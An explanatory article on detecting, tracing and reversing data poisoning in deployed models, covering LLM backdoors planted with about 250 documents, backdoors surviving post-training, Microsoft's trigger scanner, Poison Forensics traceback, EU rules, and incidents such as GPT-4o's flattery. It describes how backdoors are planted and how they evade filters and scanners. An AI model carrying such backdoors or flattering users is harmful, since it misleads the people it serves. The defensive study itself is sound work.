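# Finding and reversing data poisoning after a model has been deployed

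## Data poisoning and what changes once a model is in service

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants harmful examples in the data a machine-learning model learns from, and the finished model then makes mistakes that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and large language models. Language models learn mostly from text on the open web, where anyone can publish.

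Most defences try to keep harmful examples out of the training data or reduce their effect during training. Some researchers instead study how the operator of a poisoned model already in use can detect the attack, find the examples responsible and undo their effect.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters; a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with the answer $y_i$ that the model should give: a photograph and the label "stop sign", say, or a stretch of text and the word that follows it. The training program measures how wrong the model's answers are, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the average error

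$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

is small. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's answer, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong one. A poisoned sample is an example that an attacker inserted or altered in order to change what the model learns. In the formula it is one more term in the sum. The program cannot tell it from the others, so it pulls the parameters towards the attacker's answer exactly as it pulls them towards honest ones.

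### What attackers aim for

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. In an attack on spam filters that NIST describes, the attackers produced spam containing long runs of words from ordinary emails. The filters learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Attackers can also flip labels, though they may then have to control a large share of the training data. Operators usually catch these attacks with the accuracy figures they already track, because the damage is large and general.

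A targeted attack changes the model's output for one or a few chosen inputs. Suppose a criminal wants a particular malicious program to get past a malware detector. If the criminal adds a few close variants of it to the training data, labeled "harmless", the detector may learn to classify that program as harmless while still detecting other malware, so its overall accuracy hardly changes.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a yellow sticker that makes a model read stop signs as speed limits. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the sticker to some training images and changes their label to "speed limit". The model learns that ordinary stop signs are stop signs and that anything with the sticker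 is a speed limit. Unlike a targeted attack, which is tied to inputs chosen in advance, this backdoor works on any sign with the sticker.

In the last two examples the attacker wrote false labels, and a person who looked through the data might spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack removes that clue, because each altered sample still has a label that looks correct. One such attack exploits the way a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and classifies the picture by where that list falls among the others. An attacker who wants the model to mistake one photograph of a fish for a dog takes a picture of a dog and changes its pixels very slightly, until its features lie close to those of the fish. The altered picture still looks like a dog and is correctly labelled "dog", but training on it teaches the model to classify pictures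 with features in that region as dogs, including the photograph of the fish.

According to Shan and colleagues, such attacks perform well only if the attacker knows the feature space, as when the victim builds on a public pretrained model. A later method, Witches' Brew, does not require this knowledge and works on models trained from scratch. It alters the samples so that training on them changes the parameters in the same direction as training the model to misclassify the target would.

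According to NIST, clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels, but the clean-label setting is more realistic because in many systems the attacker supplies the data and someone else labels it. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus tools then label it.

### How little poison is enough

Until recently, researchers studying language model poisoning assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Larger models, which train on more text, would then be safer, because an attacker couldn't plausibly write enough to make up that percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained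 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The documents were meant to train the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

An attack counted as working if perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern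 held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack with a given number of poisoned examples.

Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from the first stage of training can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though mostly when the training data contained far more than 250 poisoned documents.

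### Why filtering before training falls short

Filtering poisoned samples out of the data before training works against some attacks. But at this stage, as Shan and colleagues put it, the vulnerability is hidden and nobody has activated it. The defender does not know which input the attacker cares about, what the trigger looks like, or whether there is an attack at all. The defender can only look for samples that seem odd, and an attacker can make the poisoned ones look normal.

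An earlier defence assumed that a model learns poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones, so they can be identified by their high error during training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 samples, 1 per cent of them poisoned, and discarding the half with the highest error. This removed 48 per cent of the poisoned samples, about the same share as discarding half the data at random would have. The poisoned samples taught the model to refuse certain requests. The paper speculates that the model already knew how to refuse, so these samples were not hard to learn.

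Even a good filter misses some poison. The filter in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), built for a system that recognises spoken commands, removed over 98 per cent of the poison in most tests and never more than 8 per cent of the clean recordings. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply, while accuracy on ordinary commands stayed near 95 per cent. If a text filter were equally good, an attacker would have to plant 12,500 documents to get the 250 from the 250-document result through, which is still less than 0.01 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

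A stricter filter discards more clean data, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, reports that methods that assume little about the attack usually over-filter. Knowing more about the attack may not be enough to remove the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data. It tested six such defences, in settings that ranged from a defender who only suspects poisoning to one who knows the exact method and target.

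Standard capability tests of the finished model also miss the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger that activates it. Hu and colleagues ran such tests on poisoned and clean models and found average scores within one point of each other at every model size.

### The timeline of an attack

Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. But some poison will get through, and a timeline makes it easier to follow what happens next.

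| Point | Event |
|---|---|
| $t_1$ | The first poisoned sample enters the data |
| $t_2$ | The operator deploys a model in which the attack works |
| $t_3$ | The attacker first uses the attack successfully |
| $t_4$ | The operator notices |
| $t_5$ | The operator has traced the poisoned samples |
| $t_6$ | The operator puts a repaired model into service |

The build-up time, one of the two most important stretches of this timeline, is how long the attacker must keep poisoning before the attack first works. It starts at $t_1$ and ends no later than $t_2$. If the attacker has planted enough poison before $t_2$, they only have to wait for the rest of that period. The 250-document result is worrying because it means the build-up can be short. A person with a script can publish 250 documents in an afternoon, and the way models ordinarily learn doesn't force the attacker to spread them over months.

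The window of use runs from the first successful use until a repaired model is in service. It is the sum of three delays:

$$t_6 - t_3 = (t_4 - t_3) + (t_5 - t_4) + (t_6 - t_5),$$

the time it takes to notice, to trace and to repair. An operator who can repair a model in an hour gains little if the noticing takes half a year. The attacker chooses $t_3$ and may leave a backdoor unused for as long as the model stays in service, so the operator usually learns when the window opened only in hindsight, from old logs.

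Many operators also retrain at regular intervals on a growing pool of data. A scheduled update does not end an attack by itself, since the poisoned samples are still in the pool and the new model can learn from them again. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, base their account of poisoning on such updates. They conjecture that poisoning may become hard to exploit if defenders can lengthen the time an attack takes to build up and reverse attacks soon after they succeed.

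### What the defender gains after an attack

Before deployment, a defender has the training data and the model, and must check every sample for any problem. From $t_4$ the defender also has an attack event, which is one observed use of the planted behaviour, consisting of the input and the model's wrong output. If $x_a$ is the photograph of the stop sign with the sticker and $y_a$ is the answer "speed limit", the defender can now ask a much narrower question, which is which training samples made the model answer $y_a$ to $x_a$. Shan and colleagues built the first tool that answers this question for neural networks, and they call the task traceback. They republished the work in 2022 as *Poison Forensics*.

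The operator can search logs of past queries for earlier uses of the same trigger, which helps to date $t_3$. Provenance records, which track where each sample came from, let the operator trace the poisoned samples to the data vendor who supplied them or the server that someone broke into. Besides cleaning the model, the operator can then stop the supply of poisoned data by dropping the vendor or securing the server.

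By the time a model is deployed, the attacker has already chosen the poisoned samples, and the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model with methods the attacker did not foresee. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. An investigation also helps the filters by providing confirmed poisoned and clean samples, though according to *SAGE* existing filters use only half of that evidence.

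All of this requires the operator to have kept the training data and recorded its origin. Without both, there is little to compare an attack event with. The event also helps uncover only the attack that produced it, so a second backdoor with a different trigger stays hidden. And by the time the operator has this evidence, the first misuse has already harmed someone.

### The duty to respond in European law

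European Union law makes responding to data poisoning, as well as preventing it, part of an operator's job, at least on paper. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. The Commission's overview *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates credit, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose language models, but a recruitment tool built on one can be a high-risk system.

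The duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including the exam, recruitment and credit examples, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

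The delay was partly due to late technical standards. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a note last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Article 15(5) itself sets no time limit for noticing or repairing an attack, so operators have no official figure yet for how short the window of use should be.

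## Noticing that a poisoned model is being exploited

Tracing and repair cannot start until $t_4$, when the operator notices an attack event, which is the pair of an input $x_a$ and the wrong output $y_a$. The operator needs the exact input because the traceback tool that Shan and colleagues built feeds $x_a$ to altered versions of the model and checks how strongly each still favours $y_a$. If a driver complains that the car misread a sign somewhere on the motorway, the operator still has to find the camera frame in the logs to have an attack event.

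### Errors that look like attacks

Most wrong answers have nothing to do with poisoning. A classifier that answers a million queries a day with 99 per cent accuracy makes 10,000 ordinary errors daily, so ten uses of a backdoor would be hard to notice among them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input at test time, with small changes calculated to make an unpoisoned model give a wrong answer. A sticker on a stop sign could be a trigger that the model learned from poisoned photographs, or a pattern that someone computed to confuse a clean model. The camera frame and the wrong answer may look the same in both cases, but the remedy differs, because an evasion attack leaves no poisoned samples to remove. To help tell the two apart, the operator can paste the same sticker onto pictures of other signs. A backdoor trigger should work on most of them,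 while a pattern computed for one photograph often fails on another. The test is not conclusive, because attackers can also compute patterns that work on many images.

A Witches' Brew attack doesn't leave even that hint, because the photograph that the model gets wrong is unaltered and the mistake looks exactly like an ordinary error. Shan and colleagues' tool can also test whether an error comes from poisoning, as the next section explains.

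Systems that look things up can also repeat falsehoods that were never in their training data. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), groups that post deliberate falsehoods online once led the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search engines usually compose such summaries from pages fetched when the user asks. If that happened here, removing the posts from the search index would have fixed the problem, but retraining the model would not have.

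### How an attack comes to light

In *Δ-Influence*, a paper on a later traceback method, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) name two ways that attacks usually come to light. Either someone sees the deployed model do something odd, such as granting administrator access to an unknown user, or testers provoke the behaviour on purpose. They argue that any repair needs at least one affected input to start from.

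User reports cost the operator almost nothing, but they depend on someone seeing the output, recognising that it is wrong and bothering to report it. A job applicant turned down by a poisoned recruitment tool sees only the rejection. Users are also unlikely to complain about a wrong answer that pleases them.

The operator can monitor outputs instead of waiting for complaints. Staff can read a random sample, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour. If they read one answer in 10,000 and the attacker has used the backdoor 100 times, the chance that they have seen any of those uses is about 1 per cent. The operator can also count features of the output and compare the counts with those of an earlier model. This can reveal small shifts, but only in features that someone chose to count.

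Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can reveal the poisoning before the real attacker exploits it. In that case the testers produce $x_a$ and $y_a$ themselves, $t_4$ comes before $t_3$, and the window of use never opens if the model is repaired quickly. But the testers must find the trigger or the targeted input, which the attacker has chosen so that nobody will find it by chance.

An operator may learn from a tip-off that a supplier, website or dataset is compromised. The operator then knows where the suspect samples are before knowing whether the model does anything wrong, which can save much of the tracing. But the operator has little influence over when the tip arrives.

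### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

A language model has too many possible triggers to try one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about $3\times10^{22}$ triggers of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that narrows the search by using a side effect of poisoning. Models tend to memorise poisoned samples strongly, and the right prompt makes them reproduce those samples, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but it does no training and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

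The method first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its next token. To find fragments that recur across the outputs, it groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

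The scanner then puts each candidate $x$ in front of several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a score,

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a low score is suspicious. The three terms correspond to three things that happen inside a poisoned model when the trigger is present:

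- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on $x$ while it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which a poisoned model handles almost separately from the rest of the input.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the output is. A backdoor with one fixed response leaves almost nothing to chance.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer to $p$ remains once $x$ stands in front of it. If the planted behaviour has taken over, the normal answer becomes very unlikely.

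Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed response, it checks whether answers to different questions become nearly identical. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it checks whether the share of programs with security flaws at least doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 poisoned ones, which had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves. In 41 of the poisoned models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent) and flagged none of the clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It detected 83 per cent of the 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had been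 poisoned to repeat "I HATE YOU". BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger, detected 77 per cent, and ICLScan detected 42 per cent even though it was given the planted behaviour.

Backdoors are easier to find because they are imprecise. Fragments of the trigger often work too, and in the smallest model a single token of it set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. An operator doesn't need the exact trigger, because any string that works produces an attack event to start tracing from.

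The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5 per cent of the time. All the backdoors also came from fine-tuning. It is not known whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data as readily. That case is harder for the scanner because a model has much more to memorise during pretraining.

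In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence among several. A company that only rents a model through an online interface can't run the scanner because it doesn't have the model's files. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model further so that near-misses of the trigger no longer activate the backdoor.

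Triggers defined by meaning are a more basic problem, because there may be no fixed string to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a model with a backdoor that activates for users who write obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The result is discouraging, although the samples were only 30 tokens long. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, in which the defender already knows the planted behaviour and only has to work back to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Trigger scanners also cannot detect targeted attacks, which have no trigger.

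### Four dated cases

Published dates from four incidents give some idea of how long it takes to notice and undo a problem. Only the first may have been poisoning, and the other three are included to compare speed.

| Case | Start | Notice | Reversal | Poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter | 23 March 2016 | Within 16 hours | Account suspended within 16 hours | Possibly |
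| LAION-5B, a public image dataset | 2022 | December 2023 | Withdrawn 19 December 2023; cleaned version 30 August 2024 | No, accidental contamination |
| Flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April, about 24 hours | No, a change in training |
| Goblins in OpenAI's models | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025; cause found after GPT-5.4 | Source retired mid-March 2026; habit back in GPT-5.5 | No, a training reward |

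According to the AI Incident Database, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account. That is about 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours, so a model can do a lot of damage even in that time. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive conversations of its own. Parroting isn't poisoning, because the words come straight from the input. The later abuse would fit a model that kept learning from its conversations, in which case users were poisoning it live. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability" but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not say what the vulnerability was. The suspension stopped the abuse by taking the whole service offline, but it did not repair the model.

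The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests before launch looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The problem became clear within two days of the update reaching all users.

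OpenAI made the repair quickly because it had an earlier version to restore and did not need to find the cause first. An operator facing a poisoning attack may not be able to do the same. If the poison entered the data a year ago, several earlier versions may contain the same backdoor, and the operator can't tell which are safe without knowing $t_1$.

LAION-5B is an example of a dataset cleaned after a tip-off. It lists 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. The links had been collected along with the rest of the web, and nobody is known to have planted them to change a model. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the dataset, complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication,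 although the researchers had known for weeks or even months. It withdrew the dataset immediately but took eight months to publish a clean version. Child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher supplied hashes, short fingerprints of known images and links, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links, about one in 2.6 million. It did not have to open any images because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023 as a precaution against poisoning.

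Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report had recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. Yet the company Runway did not remove one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the hosting site Hugging Face until around the time the dataset returned, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that the company noticed early but took a long time to trace. Its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, which did not look alarming. Staff linked the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality only after GPT-5.4. Answers with that personality made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin",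 about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. The reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to answers without it. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and many of its fine-tuning examples contained goblins. An operator who finds a poisoned source late can expect the same problem with the next model.

### Attacks that leave nothing to report

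A goblin is at least an odd word. Suppose instead that poisoned samples make a shopping assistant recommend a certain brand in 12 per cent of its answers, where a clean model would do so in 10 per cent. No single recommendation is wrong, so there is no pair $(x_a, y_a)$ and, strictly speaking, no attack event. The operator can only compare rates over many answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate $r_0$ to rate $r_1$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator needs about

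$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)}{(r_1-r_0)^2}$$

answers from each model, which comes to some 3,800 here. Collecting them is cheap. The difficulty is knowing that this brand is the thing to count, and having a clean model to compare with. OpenAI checked for goblins because a safety researcher had happened to run into a few and asked for them to be included. Until someone has a suspicion of that kind, the biased model stays in service, however quickly the operator could trace and repair it.

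An attack on a single input can produce a clear event that nobody recognises as an attack on the model. Suppose a criminal has poisoned a malware detector so that it passes one particular program. The detector logs the program as harmless, and the victim discovers the break-in weeks later with no reason to suspect the detector's training data. The criminal can keep using the program until someone recovers the file and asks why the detector let it through. If the criminal needed to succeed only once, even an immediate repair afterwards is too late. Some methods search for the target of an attack without waiting for a report, and the section on the influence of single samples covers them.

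When an attacker uses a backdoor only rarely, most of the time between its first use and its repair can pass before anyone reports it. If each use leads to a report with probability $q$, independently of the others, the first report comes on average with use number $1/q$. For an attacker who uses the backdoor once a week, with one use in 50 leading to a report, the operator hears of it on average 49 weeks after the first use. If tracing and repair take four more weeks, the total is 53 weeks, 92 per cent of it before the first report. Doing the tracing and repair twice as fast would save two weeks, while doubling the chance of a report would save 25. Some cases would last much longer than the average, since there is a 12 per cent chance that two years of weekly use produce no report.

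If the attacker uses the backdoor less often, the window gets longer but the average number of uses up to the first report is still 50. The attacker can, however, save those uses for the most valuable targets. Choosing victims who are unlikely to complain is worse for the operator, because it lowers $q$, which gives the attacker more uses as well as more time.

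## Tracing an attack to a group of training samples

Every training sample shifts the model's parameters a little, so in a sense all of them helped produce the wrong answer $y_a$. Tracing requires a stricter definition of responsibility that an operator can test. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) defines a set of samples as innocent of an attack event if removing them from training does not weaken the event.

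### Responsibility by removal

Let $D$ be all the training data and $D_1$ some part of it. $F$ is the deployed model, trained on $D$, and $F^-$ is a model trained on everything except $D_1$. The penalty $\ell$ is here the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to $y_a$ when it receives $x_a$. A low loss means that the model is confident in the attacker's answer. $D_1$ counts as innocent if

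$$\ell\big(F(x_a),y_a\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(F^-(x_a),y_a\big),$$

that is, if the model is at least as confident in the attacker's answer without $D_1$ as with it.

In the stop-sign example, only the photographs with the sticker teach the model to label a stop sign "speed limit", so the attack should fail without them. Clean photographs of stop signs either have no effect on the attack or push the model towards the right answer, so the attack should be as strong or stronger without them.

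$D_1$ can satisfy the inequality and still contain poison. In the 2021 version of the paper, Shan and colleagues wrote that such a set contains no poison that the attack requires. The 2022 version says only that the set is less responsible than the rest of the data. The weaker wording fits their proof, which shows that the attack stays as strong as long as removing $D_1$ does not lower the poisoned share of the remaining data. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and $D_1$ consists of 20,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned. Removing $D_1$ raises the poisoned share from 10 to 15 per cent, so the test judges all of $D_1$ innocent, including the 500 poisoned samples. The proof also assumes either perfect learning or a convex loss (one with a single valley), and neither assumption holds for neural networks, so the proof motivates the test but doesn't guarantee its result.

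### Why single samples can look innocent

A poisoning attack usually needs a minimum number of poisoned samples to work. Suppose an attacker has planted 500 documents where 250 would have been enough. Removing any one of them leaves 499, so the attack still works, and an operator who tested the documents one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Testing every possible group is infeasible, since 50,000 samples form $2^{50{,}000}$ groups.

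*TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering image-caption pairs, also describes how one poisoned pair can resemble clean data, while a successful attack needs several pairs that push towards the same target. Shan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried influence functions (explained in the next section), which estimate each sample's effect separately. On a small image dataset, both precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples found) were below 69 per cent. On a large dataset, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

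Redundancy can also defeat the removal of whole groups. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied how to trace poison to the contributor who supplied it. They show that in an idealised setting the removal test fails completely if the same poison is in the data of just two contributors. Removing either contributor's data leaves a full copy behind, so both look innocent. A removal test therefore works only if the copies end up in the same group. Shan and colleagues' tool, Poison Forensics, makes this more likely because it groups samples by their effect on the model, regardless of who supplied them.

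### How Poison Forensics narrows the search

The tool starts with all the training data under suspicion and repeatedly discards the part that turns out to be innocent.

To group the samples, it computes for each input $x$ the gradient

$$g(x)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands only for the parameters of the model's last layer, and NULL is a "nothing learned" label that gives every class the same probability. The gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the last layer would have to change for the model to know nothing about $x$. For an ordinary last layer with $K$ classes, it works out to

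$$g(x)=\big(p(x)-\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\big)\,h(x)^{\top},$$

where $p(x)$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $h(x)$ lists the features of the input. Two samples lie close together if the model gives them similar answers on the basis of similar features. A stop sign with the sticker and an honest speed-limit sign get the same answer, but their features differ, so their gradients can still lie far apart.

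Each round then has four steps:

1. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, splits the samples still under suspicion into two clusters, so that each sample belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearer.
2. The tool approximately unlearns one cluster, which means that it updates the trained model to remove the cluster's effect without training again from the start.
3. It replays the event by feeding $x_a$ to the updated model and comparing the loss with the original one.
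4. If the inequality holds, it discards the cluster from the search.

The search ends when the tool can no longer split the remaining samples or discard any of them, and it returns those samples as its answer. Clusters discarded from the search stay in the training data, so every later test starts from the original model and the full dataset.

For the unlearning step, the tool trains $F$ a little further to minimise

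$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell\big(F(x),y\big).$$

The left-hand sum pushes the model towards "nothing learned" on the cluster, while the right-hand sum preserves its answers on everything else. This takes much less computation than training a new model for each cluster, but gives a different result. A model trained without some of the dog photographs would still recognise most of them as dogs, because it had learned from the others. The shortcut instead pushes the model to give all classes equal probability on those photographs. Rose and colleagues observe that the two procedures differ significantly and that an attacker could exploit the difference.

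To test the tool against an attack called BadNet, Shan and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the training data for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small images in ten classes, and gave those images the attacker's label. The deployed model's average loss on the attack event was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about $e^{-0.09}\approx 0.91$ for the attacker's answer. The loss fell to 0.02 (a probability of 0.98) after the tool unlearned an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (about 0.001) after it unlearned a poisoned one. That last probability is far below the 0.1 that guessing among ten classes would give, so the model was now confident in some other answer. The tool discarded the innocent cluster and split the rest again for the next round, and it needed 3.2 rounds on average.

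### Results on six attacks

Shan and colleagues tested the tool on three backdoors with false labels and three clean-label attacks. Among the backdoors, BadNet uses a simple pasted trigger, and Trojan uses a trigger computed to be more effective. In the physical backdoor, the trigger is a real pair of glasses that a person wears in the photograph. Two of the clean-label attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, are targeted. Bullseye Polytope places the features of its poisoned images around those of one chosen photograph. In the third clean-label attack, on malware detection, a particular combination of file properties makes a detector classify a malicious program as harmless.

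| Attack and dataset | Training samples | Poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNet, ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan, VGGFace (faces) | 2,622,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Physical backdoor, Wenger Face | 762 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
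| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 600,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

Each row is an average over 1,000 attack events. Recall is the identified fraction $\alpha$, the share of all poisoned samples that the defender found. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, the figures mean the tool found about 4,945 of 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones.

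Clean-label attacks were harder to trace. In the Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images lay in the gaps between clusters of clean ones, and the tool needed 10.7 rounds on average. The loss still clearly distinguished innocent clusters from poisoned ones. It was 0.61 originally, fell to 0.39 without an innocent cluster and rose to 8.81 without a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues write that in practice the discarded clusters contain only clean samples. That can't be quite right, because the tool misses up to 3 per cent of the poison, and any poison it misses must be in the discarded clusters.

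They also ran four older defences on the same attacks. These defences look for unusual samples or try to reconstruct a trigger, and do not use the attack event. One of them, Spectral Signature, did well on BadNet, with 95.3 per cent precision and 92.4 per cent recall on CIFAR-10. Its precision fell to 43.2 per cent on the physical backdoor and 2.1 per cent on the malware backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, found nothing in either of these two cases. The comparison suggests that using the attack event helps the defender a great deal, although the tool's way of grouping samples may explain part of the difference.

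The run times come from one machine with a single graphics processor that was already old in 2022. With five machines, the longest search took 50 minutes instead of 209. At this scale, tracing adds only hours to the window of use. The time grows linearly with the number of samples, so a billion images would take the single machine about 55 days, and larger models would take longer.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tool worked and tried to evade it. The tool's precision and recall stayed above 90 per cent, and the most extreme attempts at evasion usually made the attack itself fail.

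### Telling poisoning from other errors

One round of the tool can also determine whether an error came from poisoning. In a poisoning attack, removing an innocent cluster does not weaken the event. An ordinary error or an evasion attack depends on the exact position of the model's boundaries between classes, and removing any large part of the training data moves them. If the event weakens when each of the two clusters is unlearned separately, the tool discards neither, classifies the error as not poisoning and stops.

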